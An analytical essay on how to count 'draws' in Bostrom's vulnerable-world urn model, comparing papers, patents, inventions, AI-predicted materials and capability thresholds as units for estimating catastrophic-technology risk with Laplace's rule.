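OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, holds 49 million peer-reviewed journal articles from 1800 to 2024, according to *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) cites growth estimates that range from about 5% to 8 or 9% a year, so annual output doubles every 9 to 15 years.

These figures give a rough number of papers per year. If the literature had always grown by 5% a year, the latest year's papers would make up just under 5% of the total, or about 2.3 million. At 8.5% growth, they would come to about 3.8 million.

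Output grows so fast that most of the papers people will have written by the end of this century don't exist yet. Under Laplace's rule with a uniform prior, growth of 5% a year gives a 39% chance of a black ball in the next decade, and 8.5% gives 56%, without counting any papers AI might add. Both figures are higher than the 32% for researcher-years, and both assume that every paper has the same hazard.

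### The equal-odds rule

The closest thing to evidence for a constant chance per paper comes from the study of creativity. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, under which each work a scientist produces has, on average, the same chance of being a hit. *Does Quantity Make a Difference?* (2015) summarises his reasoning that breakthrough ideas are improbable and come by chance, so people who try more often have more of them.

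*Scientific Creativity* explains why hits should be rare. A creative idea has to meet several criteria at once, and its scores on them are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the idea worthless. Most combinations of ideas are therefore worthless and a few are extremely good, and anyone who wants more good ones has to risk producing proportionately more bad ones.

Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as

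H = ρT + u

T is the number of papers a scientist has written, H is the number of hits, ρ is the hit rate, and u is the amount by which that scientist departs from the average. With a hit rate of 5%, someone who writes 40 papers can expect two hits and someone who writes 200 can expect ten. The rule also requires that prolific scientists have the same hit rate as other scientists.

Forthmann and Dumas tested this on old data about 50 American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon had written as first author correlated at 0.86 with the number of those papers cited at least once, and at 0.61 with total citations. A model with one hit rate for everybody predicted the data better than an ordinary regression line, but the best model gave each surgeon a separate hit rate. One surgeon, Elsberg, was among the most prolific of the 50 and had one of the lowest hit rates. The sample is small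 and contains only eminent surgeons, and a single citation is a very low bar for a hit.

*Quantity and/or Quality?* found that researchers who publish more papers also publish more high-impact papers, with constant or increasing returns in most fields. The equal-odds rule predicts constant returns, but increasing returns contradict it because they mean that prolific researchers have a higher hit rate. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) compared the work of the most productive tenth of scientists with everyone else's and found a significant link between productivity and quality. Under the equal-odds rule, the average quality of a scientist's papers would not depend on how many they publish.

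Erkol, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency pays off in science*, studied the publication records of Nobel laureates and concluded that consistently producing high-quality work may be the best route to success. This is hard to reconcile with treating each paper as a lottery ticket. *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports a similar problem outside science. In tests where people came up with as many ideas as they could, the relation between quantity and quality depended on how open they were to new experience.

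So hits rise with output, but some researchers have much better odds than others. The urn model still works if the mix of strong and weak researchers stays the same, because twice as many papers then produce roughly twice as many hits.

The more serious difficulty is that these studies mostly compare researchers with one another, while the estimate of future risk depends on comparing hit rates over time. Knowing that two surgeons had the same hit rate in 1970 doesn't tell us whether the typical rate had halved by 2020. The studies also count any paper that other researchers notice as a hit, and such papers are far more common than black balls. A discovery can also be a black ball without being cited, because a recipe for ruin would work just as well if only one person read it.

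### Split, empty and missing papers

One discovery can fill several papers. The historian Jerome Lamy complained to AFP (2023) that academics are "forced to slice up their papers" to publish more of them. Researchers also publish the same work twice legitimately, first at a conference and then in a journal. Li and colleagues found 2,461 such pairs in OpenAlex, published an average of two and a half years apart. In 97.7% of the pairs, no later paper cited both versions, so other researchers treated them as separate contributions.

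Many entries in databases of papers contain no discovery. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, checked a sample that other researchers had taken from SciSciNet, an open database of scientific papers. About 20% of the entries they could match to a more detailed catalogue were not research. The sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, and 1.5 million books and proceedings. It also included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Careful filtering removes most of these entries, but the number of papers left depends on the filter.

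Secret work causes the opposite problem. Papers on fission stopped appearing while physicists were building the bomb, and Milojević found that the overall number of articles in American physics journals fell fivefold during the Second World War, while astronomy had no such drop.

A defender of the paper count could answer that a secret discovery isn't a draw until it gets out. That answer works for dangers from small groups, which mostly depend on what others publish, but not for dangers from governments, which can build and use a weapon that no journal has described.

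### Counting phrases in titles

Even with perfect records, the number of papers could grow much faster than the number of ideas. Milojević tried to measure ideas separately, using the titles of about 440,000 physics articles, 155,000 astronomy articles and 19.6 million biomedical articles, covering between 67 and 125 years. She split the titles into phrases of up to three words, counting "mass-energy equivalence" as a different phrase from "mass" or "energy". She then counted the different phrases in a fixed sample of 10,000 phrases, or about 3,000 articles. More distinct phrases mean that the articles cover a wider range of ideas.

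The sample of titles has a fixed size because a larger one would contain more distinct phrases even if the field had not broadened. The method can detect when 1 or 2% of the articles come from another field. For example, a spike in astronomy in 1963 was caused by 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* that a database had filed under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

The number of articles per year rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the breadth of what they covered grew only by a factor of a few. Milojević describes the growth in articles as exponential and the growth in breadth as linear. In physics, breadth didn't change when the number of papers fell during the war, and it grew fastest in the 1970s, when output was flat.

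This is good evidence that the number of papers is a poor guide to the range of subjects people work on, but weaker evidence about the number of new ideas. A sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so the measure couldn't have risen a hundredfold from a starting point above 100. It also counts the variety of topics at one time, so it wouldn't change if physicists replaced a thousand old topics with a thousand new ones. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) objects that the measure weights every phrase equally, although some are much more informative than others.

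### Measuring disruption

Another approach is to ask whether a paper replaced earlier work or added to it. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, used the CD index, which looks at what later authors cite. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the papers it was based on. The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

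F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. It runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that completely displaces it. Five years after publication, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scored −0.22. Both papers reported work that later won a Nobel Prize.

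Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. *Nature* published a later version of the study as *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023).

### The dispute over missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of this decline comes from bad records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1, whatever its content.

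Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a disruption score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left these papers out of the published histograms, but they were still included in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in the average score for papers almost disappeared. They then opened 100 papers from SciSciNet that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. Older records are more often incomplete, so they attribute the falling average to better databases rather than less disruptive science.

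Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains without these papers. They took SciSciNet, the database their critics preferred, left out every paper without references, and still found a fall of 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also reran their critics' regression, which adjusts for missing references, on the original data and found a fall of 0.082, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

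They blamed much of the problem on the choice of database. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the index used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. Editorials and other non-research items, which rarely cite anything, had also fallen from 40% to 8% of the SciSciNet sample.

The reply makes it hard to believe that the whole decline is an artefact, but it leaves a much smaller decline than the original. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the raw averages, though the regression also adjusts for other changes in citation habits. Some of the other evidence doesn't use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies on the question, includes one by Shu and Pan that analysed the text of 25 million papers and found a declining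 share of work that departs from established paradigms.

### Did highly disruptive papers become more common?

For the urn model, the number of papers at the top of the scale matters more than the average. The average could fall because researchers publish as many breakthroughs as before but many more routine papers.

That is roughly what Park and colleagues found. The number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed nearly constant from 1945 to 2010, while the total number of papers grew greatly. On its own, this result is open to the same objection, because papers with missing references score at the top of the scale. But Li and colleagues found the same thing in 41 million OpenAlex papers with complete reference records. The number scoring above 0.3, about the top 1%, was stable from 1965 to 2020.

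*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compares fields of different sizes, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It estimates what percentage of a field's new papers rank in the top 5% for disruption. The last column is that percentage multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
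|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has only about seven times as many disruptive ones. The other two studies found no increase at all. Their different thresholds may explain the discrepancy. In Li and colleagues' data, the top 5% begins at a score of just 0.02, so it includes many barely disruptive papers.

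Chu and Evans think large fields stagnate because nobody can read everything. Overloaded readers fall back on the papers they already know, and new ideas compete for attention. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans say their data can't rule out other causes.

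If they are right, some of the missing breakthroughs may be in papers that hardly anyone has read. Experimenters similarly split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. A dangerous method in a neglected paper is still a risk, because somebody may find it later.

The number of highly disruptive papers has not kept up with the total. If annual output grew by 5% a year from 1945 to 2010, it rose about 24-fold. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant over that period, the chance that a given paper was highly disruptive fell to about 1/24 of its 1945 level. Someone who thinks black balls come from disruptive research should therefore not hold the hazard per paper fixed, especially if AI makes papers easier to write.

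The estimated chance of a black ball changes considerably depending on which papers count as draws. Suppose only highly disruptive papers count, and the same number have been published each year for the 80 years since 1945. The next decade then adds one-eighth as many draws as those 80 years did, and Laplace's rule gives an 11% chance of a black ball in that decade, compared with 39% if every paper is a draw.

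But a dangerous paper doesn't have to be disruptive. A cheap way to enrich uranium with lasers would build on existing work, and later papers would probably cite that work too, so it might get a low disruption score. Some dangers also come from combining things that people already know, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike". Li and colleagues measured unusual combinations by looking for papers that cite journals rarely cited together. The number of highly unusual papers and their share of the total have both grown rapidly since 1965. Park and colleagues found that combinations were becoming less unusual on average, but both findings can be true if the typical paper has become more conventional while highly unusual papers have become more common. If black balls come from unusual combinations, the number of draws may have grown even faster than the number of papers.

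## Counting inventions

A new combination of ideas is dangerous only if it works. Economists define an invention as a recipe that works, so counting inventions leaves out the editorials, failed projects and repeat confirmations that inflate the other counts. Several models of economic growth already treat new ideas as random draws. They are very similar to Bostrom's urn, except that the balls differ in productivity instead of colour.

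### Inventions as record-breaking draws

By the early 1990s, American industry employed far more scientists and engineers than it had a few decades earlier, and productivity had kept rising, but American inventors were getting about as many patents a year as before. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explained this by treating research as sampling. In the model, each idea is a technique for producing some good, and its quality is a random draw from a probability distribution. Patents become harder to get as the best existing techniques improve.

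An earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, gives the steps. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same good. The first idea always does, and the second does half the time. In general, the best of I random draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the latest one is the best with probability 1/I. The expected number of patents after I ideas is therefore

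1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I ≈ ln I + 0.577

The expected number of patents is about 5 after 100 ideas, 10 after 10,000 and 14 after a million, for any continuous distribution. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the chance that an idea earns a patent eventually falls at the same rate, and the number of patents per year levels off.

Because patents rise with the logarithm of all past research, every 1% added to that total brings the same number of patents. Davidson used a 1% increase in total research as a trial in his AGI forecasts, so in Kortum's model, counting Davidson's trials amounts to counting inventions.

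But an idea can be a black ball without breaking a productivity record. Suppose destructiveness is also a random draw, and any idea above some fixed level of destructiveness is a black ball. The millionth idea is then as likely to be black as the first. But only about one idea in a million earns a patent by that stage, so each patent represents far more ideas than it used to, and the hazard per patent rises even though the hazard per idea is constant. This rise matters less if researchers forget the ideas they reject, but a destructive idea could easily be useless as a product and still be worth remembering to somebody.

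### Combining ingredients

Kortum's model doesn't explain where ideas come from. In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station cross-pollinates plant varieties. Each successful idea can then be used in later combinations.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on these models, works through an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, researchers get 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Those make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and testing them adds another 61 ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then explodes, with 1.6 million possible ideas to investigate in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

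The essay supposes that each test costs $1 million. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research, it could have tested 21 million pairs that year, enough for the fifth round but far too few for the sixth. From then on, progress depends on how many ideas people can afford to test, because they will never run out of untested ones. Weitzman's main conclusion is that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

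*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) combines the two models and allows recipes with any number of ingredients. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and 266 give about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof heard an early version of this calculation and asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

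Jones wanted to know how growth could continue if excellent recipes are extremely rare. Kortum's model needs a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail of very good ideas, to turn a steady flow of patents into steady percentage growth. With a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, improvements become scarce much faster. In the essay's example, half of all recipes have a productivity above 0, about one in six are above 1, and it takes more than 3 million attempts on average to find one above 5. Jones proves that if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset this scarcity and keep productivity growing at a constant rate.

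### Possible recipes and tested recipes

Anyone who counts recipes as draws has to decide whether to count all possible recipes or only those somebody has tested. Suppose each recipe independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a black ball. With 30 ingredients, the chance that at least one possible recipe is black is about 0.1%. With 40 ingredients it is 67%, and with 43 it is 99.98%. If each recipe's chance were one in a quadrillion instead, it would take only ten more ingredients to reach the same odds.

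But a recipe that nobody has tried can't hurt anyone. If people make 21 million tests a year and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a black ball, the yearly risk is about 1 in 48,000. Adding an ingredient doubles the number of recipes in the urn but doesn't change this risk, which would double only if people ran twice as many tests.

The tested recipe is therefore the better unit for Weitzman's model, and AI raises the risk by raising the number of tests. Even a millionfold increase in tests wouldn't nearly empty the urn, because twenty extra ingredients multiply the number of recipes by a million. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* makes a similar point with the American patent office's classification system, which has over 150,000 subclasses. Treating each as an ingredient gives more than 10^45,000 combinations. An AI system could still greatly speed up invention by guessing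 which combinations are worth testing.

The distinction doesn't fix the count in Jones's model, because researchers have already evaluated its 2^N recipes. Each new ingredient therefore doubles the number of evaluated recipes, and a fixed hazard on each of them leads to disaster just as quickly. Jones asks whether researchers could evaluate so many. He suggests that they immediately discard bad recipes, such as chicken ice cream, and spend time only on good ones, as chess grandmasters do with lines of play. If so, nobody has built or even written down most of the "evaluated" recipes, and it would be strange to count each as a draw.

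Counting only the recipes that beat the previous best works much better. In the simplest version of Jones's model, each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients per year, and the number of record-breaking recipes per year is proportional to the number of researchers.

This gives AI a different multiplier from the one in Kortum's model. Suppose research effort has always grown by 4% a year, then jumps tenfold and stays there. Patents at first jump tenfold in both models. After ten years, total past research is five times as large as it was at the jump. In Kortum's model, this makes records harder to break, and patents fall back to twice their old rate. In the simplest version of Jones's model, they stay at ten times the old rate. Anyone who uses inventions as the unit still has to choose between these models before estimating AI's effect on the count.

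Both models also assume that draws are independent. Jones says that recipes sharing many ingredients might have related productivities, and leaves this for future work. Such a relationship could matter a great deal for black balls. Any given ingredient appears in half of the 2^N recipes, so if enriched uranium makes a recipe dangerous, adding it to the list of ingredients adds a huge number of dangerous recipes at once. Most of them would be versions of the same few bombs. Counting each as a separate risk would be a mistake, and it may make more sense to count the arrival of enriched uranium as the draw.

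### Patents

Patented inventions are the easiest to count. An examiner is supposed to check that each one is new, which should remove most repeats. However, some inventors prefer secrecy, and governments can order a patent kept secret.

The patent record can look flat or steeply rising, depending on the years compared. Jones notes that American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, the pattern Kortum set out to explain. In 2019, the American patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to American inventors.

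Part of the disagreement is about whose patents to include. Kortum acknowledged in a footnote that his series would have clearly risen if he had counted every patent granted in the United States. He left out foreign inventors' patents because most came from research done abroad, and he was comparing patents with American research. Jones prefers the total, because a country's growth depends on the ideas people use there, wherever they came from. Neither series is right for the urn model, because the whole world draws from the same urn. A worldwide count should include each invention once, no matter how many countries grant a patent on it.

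Legal reforms since 1980 may also have changed what a patent means by making one easier to get. Jones therefore looks at "breakthrough" patents, which Kelly and colleagues identify by wording that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The number of breakthroughs per year rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but not steadily. It collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Output per person grew steadily throughout. Jones suspects that long delays and measurement problems explain this mismatch, so the eightfold rise in breakthrough patents may not reflect an eightfold rise in invention.

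These choices change the estimated risk. If patenting has been flat for 70 years, Laplace's rule with a uniform prior gives a 12.5% chance of a black ball in the following decade. The chance rises to 32% if the count has always grown by 3.9% a year, the average for breakthrough patents between 1950 and 2002.

### Lists of inventions, and what goes on them

The main alternative to counting patents is to use a list of important inventions chosen by a historian or another expert. A good list leaves out trivial patents and includes inventions that nobody patented. But people need time to find out which inventions matter, so a list may include fewer recent inventions even if invention hasn't slowed. The expert also has to decide whether nuclear fission, the reactor and the bomb are one entry or three.

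Drugs let us see how much that last choice matters, because chemists have a standard way to divide a molecule into parts called functional groups. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) applies the method to patented anti-allergy drugs, with these groups as the ingredients. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined groups that earlier drugs had already used, and only 13% introduced a new group. The share of drugs that introduce a new group has fallen over time, while the share that recombine existing groups has risen.

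Invention in this field would therefore appear to be declining if we counted new ingredients, but thriving if we counted new combinations. Teng's model of the drug industry produces both trends. New ingredients become harder to find, but the growing stock of old ones leaves more to combine, and economic growth continues. If researchers could no longer recombine ingredients, growth in the model would fall by 80% in the short run and eventually stop.

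It isn't obvious which count is better for black balls. A functional group that nobody has used in a drug seems more likely to surprise us than a rearrangement of familiar ones, which favours counting ingredients. But Bostrom's "safe first strike" is a combination, which favours counting combinations. The 79% figure may not apply elsewhere, because anti-allergy drugs are a narrow field with fairly simple molecules. But Jones cites broader evidence in the same direction, from a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades.

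### Multiple discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected many cases like this in the 1920s, and Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. In the urn model, two people who independently invent the same thing have made two attempts but removed only one ball.

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and each inventor finds one at random, independently of the others. Ten inventors find about 9.6 different balls on average, a hundred find about 63, and a thousand find practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in attempts raises the number of inventions by a factor of 6.6, and the second by a factor of only 1.6. If one of the balls is black, the chance that somebody finds it rises from 9.6% to 63% to nearly 100%. Multiplying a thousand attempts by a fixed 1% hazard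 would give an expected ten black balls, although the urn holds only one.

The growth models treat this problem differently. Kortum assumes that ideas arrive one at a time and that no two have exactly the same quality, which keeps the mathematics simple but rules out rediscovery. Jones allows for duplication with the same kind of exponent, λ, that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for crowding. Teng models duplication directly as "idea coincidence", in which a firm finds an ingredient that is new to it but that another firm has already discovered. Coincidences become more common as the stock of known ingredients grows, so the number of apparent discoveries can rise while the number of real ones falls.

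Repeat discoveries still matter for safety. If one inventor finds a black ball and keeps it secret, a second inventor may publish it. Counting distinct inventions shows how many dangerous things people have found, but not how many people have found each one.

### DeepMind's crystals and the A-Lab

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its machine-learning system for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures. A database of the structures DeepMind considered stable has 384,870 entries. In the same month, a group at Berkeley reported results from the A-Lab, a laboratory where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the products. The A-Lab had attempted 58 predicted compounds, and the group claimed that it had made 41 new ones in 17 days, or 43 with some human help.

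If all these materials were real inventions, AI would already have enormously increased the number of inventions in one field. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, chemists' main list of known crystals, has only about 200,000 entries.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined samples of DeepMind's predictions. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. They argue that a compound becomes a material only when it has some use, so DeepMind should have claimed new crystalline compounds, not new materials. About 11% of the entries in the stable database contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, and Cheetham and Seshadri think many of these entries are impractical for that reason.

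Their most serious complaint is that DeepMind's calculations can make a variation on a known crystal look like a new, orderly one. One predicted compound contains terbium and samarium, each in its own place in the crystal. Atoms of the two elements have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, giving the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. The calculations miss this because they effectively assume a temperature of absolute zero, where nothing favours random mixing.

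Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the stable database and matched all ten to known structures. If a quarter of the entries, almost 100,000 crystals, had new structures, ten random picks would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. The ten matches are good evidence that most entries are variations on known structures, but the sample is too small to show that nearly all of them are.

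The case against the A-Lab is stronger because critics checked every claim. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 products and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab had misidentified most of them. Two-thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms mix at random, which the software had mistaken for new, ordered ones. The A-Lab had identified a few correctly, but other chemists had already reported them.

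Leeman and colleagues mostly used the A-Lab's own test of novelty, which was whether a compound was missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, so the dispute wasn't just about definitions. They praised the robots and the software's ability to plan reasonable syntheses, but objected to the automated reading of X-ray patterns, which looked for signs of the intended compound without properly ruling out known ones.

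Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, reports that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered crystals as new ordered ones. His example is TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that Microsoft's MatterGen system predicted. When chemists made it, the elements were in exactly the predicted proportions, but the tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed at random instead of in the ordered arrangement that was supposed to make the compound new.

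Even with perfect measurements, chemists would have trouble counting new materials. Leeman and colleagues give the example of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, which can mix in any proportion. Counting every 10% step as a new material gives nine mixtures, while counting every 1% step gives 99. But a trace of another element can greatly change how silicon conducts electricity, so no single step size would work for both the salts and silicon.

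The table applies Laplace's rule to these claims, treating the 200,000 entries in the crystal database as clean draws and adding each set of new ones in turn.

| What counts as a new draw | Number of new draws | Chance of a black ball among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every structure GNoME predicted | 2.2 million | 92% |
| Every structure listed as stable | 384,870 | 66% |
| Every compound the A-Lab claimed without human help | 41 | 0.02% |
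| Every A-Lab product that Leeman and colleagues accepted as new | 0 | 0% |

It is implausible that publishing a database of crystals carried a 66% chance of destroying civilization. Most of the entries are predicted crystals that nobody has tried to make, and many are small changes to crystals that chemists have handled safely for decades, so there is no reason to assign them the same hazard as the compounds already in the database.

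The compounds may still matter later. In earlier work, Cheetham and Seshadri looked at major advances in materials, including lithium-ion batteries and high-temperature superconductors, and found that most came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. A compound can therefore sit in a database for years before anyone learns what it can do. Someone who counts inventions would date the draw to the day a chemist first made the compound, before anyone knew its most important use.

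## Counting capabilities

If each new capability is one draw, a crystal recorded in a database for thirty years doesn't count as a draw until some kind of actor can use it to do something new, at a stated cost and reliability.

### The case for capabilities

The best reason to count capabilities is that an idea can't hurt anyone until somebody can act on it, which also fits Bostrom's formal hypothesis. Counting capabilities also excludes much of the irrelevant material that the other counts include. Six laboratories that confirm fission add nothing to the total, and neither does an editorial or a patent on a useless gadget, but a secret weapon counts even if no journal has described it.

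Three of Bostrom's imaginary scenarios show what the description of a capability has to include.

| Scenario | What it takes | What it does | Black ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person and an afternoon | Produces a portable thermonuclear bomb | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people and a year | Produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
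| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people and a year | Produces a disease that kills billions after a single release | Yes |

The same people would need the same amount of time to produce moderately easy nukes or moderately easy bio-doom, but the damage would differ greatly. Most cities would probably survive moderately easy nukes. A single team that succeeded at moderately easy bio-doom could wreck civilization, and Bostrom thinks some team probably would within a few years.

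The cost of a capability determines how many people can use it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people worldwide. If only fifty people on Earth could build a bomb, probably none of them would be among the 8,000, but if anyone could build one, hundreds of cities might be lost, even though no single attacker could destroy civilization.

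A fall in cost can therefore be a draw even if nobody invents anything. Bostrom suggests that some black-ball technologies might at first need special equipment, so only experts in a certain type of laboratory could use them, and that several years might pass before an average person could. A count of capabilities includes a second draw at the end of this period, when the technology becomes much more dangerous.

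### Where to put the thresholds

Unlike papers, capabilities come in degrees, so the number of draws depends on which changes we count. Suppose the price of a dangerous procedure falls from $1 billion to $1,000 over several decades. Counting every tenfold fall as a new capability gives six draws, while counting every halving gives about 20. If the only threshold is $10,000, there is one draw, near the end of the period.

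Laplace's rule gives nearly the same estimate whether each draw is a halving or a tenfold fall in price, because the choice multiplies past and future draws by the same factor. Counting equal amounts of money instead does matter. If every $1,000 off the price is a draw, the fall from $1 billion to $100 million contains 900,000 draws, while the fall from $10,000 to $1,000 contains nine. Almost all the draws would then lie in the past, although ordinary people can afford the procedure only at the end.

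Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a simple model of how quickly danger grows with the number of people who have a capability. In the model, E is the number of actors who could end civilization, and P is each actor's chance of doing so in a given year.

chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time of a civilization is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of actors able to end it and P is each actor's chance per year of doing so. Doubling E therefore halves the median survival time. To estimate E, Sotos searched a medical database and found that about 180,000 authors had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

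The estimate of E is almost certainly too high. Sotos's definition counts only actors who can both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and publishing five papers is weak evidence of that. He also assumes that a single attack is always enough. Bostrom is less sure how destructive a new weapon would be. He thinks that if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the limit may be roughly equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of willing attackers then matters only if the original number was barely enough, and he estimates that it would reduce the risk by about 5% or 10%, whereas in Sotos's model it would halve the risk.

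Bostrom's reasoning supports thresholds that are equal multiples apart, such as every tenfold increase in the number of able actors. But this is still a choice, and no measurement would settle it.

### Thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have already written down capability thresholds for their own models. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had prepared for a model with this ability. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. In July 2025, OpenAI also took a precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, which roughly means being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.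 OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help.

These announcements could count as two draws, because each company had a model that might have crossed a threshold. They could count as one, because both thresholds are about helping people with limited expertise, and the world acquires that capability only once. They could count as none, because neither company had shown that its model could do it. The dates mark when the companies stopped being confident that their models were below the thresholds, so the capability itself might have arrived later or not at all.

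A short list of thresholds also limits how many draws anyone can record. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. That allowed at most six draws, however capable the models became. Splitting each level into ten would have raised the maximum to sixty. Such thresholds are useful for deciding when to add safeguards, but they are a poor measure of how quickly capabilities arrive, because the number of crossings depends heavily on how many thresholds the company set.

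### Ten thousand software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

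The model's discovery of ten thousand flaws could count as one draw or as ten thousand. Each flaw might let somebody attack a particular program and needs its own repair, so each could be a separate capability. But programmers had introduced the flaws before the model found them, and only the ability to find so many was new in April. Anyone who knew about that ability could have predicted a long list of flaws. Counting the ability as a danger and then adding ten thousand independent dangers would be double counting, because they all come from that ability.

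The number of draws also depends on how severe a flaw must be to count. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that the model flagged 23,019 potential flaws in open-source projects, of which 6,202 had an estimated severity of high or critical. Counting all of them gives about 3.7 times as many draws as counting only the high and critical ones.

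Finding a software flaw can make the world safer. Anthropic's partners were looking for flaws so that people could repair them, but a criminal could use the same flaws to break in. Ten thousand findings could therefore be very good or very bad news depending on who made them, so it makes no sense to assign every finding the same hazard. It is better to count the ability to find flaws as one draw, and to ask separately who has that ability and what they do with it.

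The number of draws can rise without any new invention. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organizations would get access if they met its security requirements, which would roughly quadruple the number of organizations with the capability. This adds about 150 draws if each additional able actor counts as one, but none if we define the actor as "a vetted company".

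Finding a flaw is also only the first step in repairing it, so the number of open flaws matters more than the number ever found. Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reported that the company warned of a dangerous transition period while models find flaws faster than organizations fix them. Suppose people find 100 flaws a week and repair 40. After ten weeks, attackers could still use 600 known flaws. If people instead repaired each flaw within a week, no more than about 100 would be open at once, even after a year in which they found 5,200.

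### Vulnerabilities that open and close

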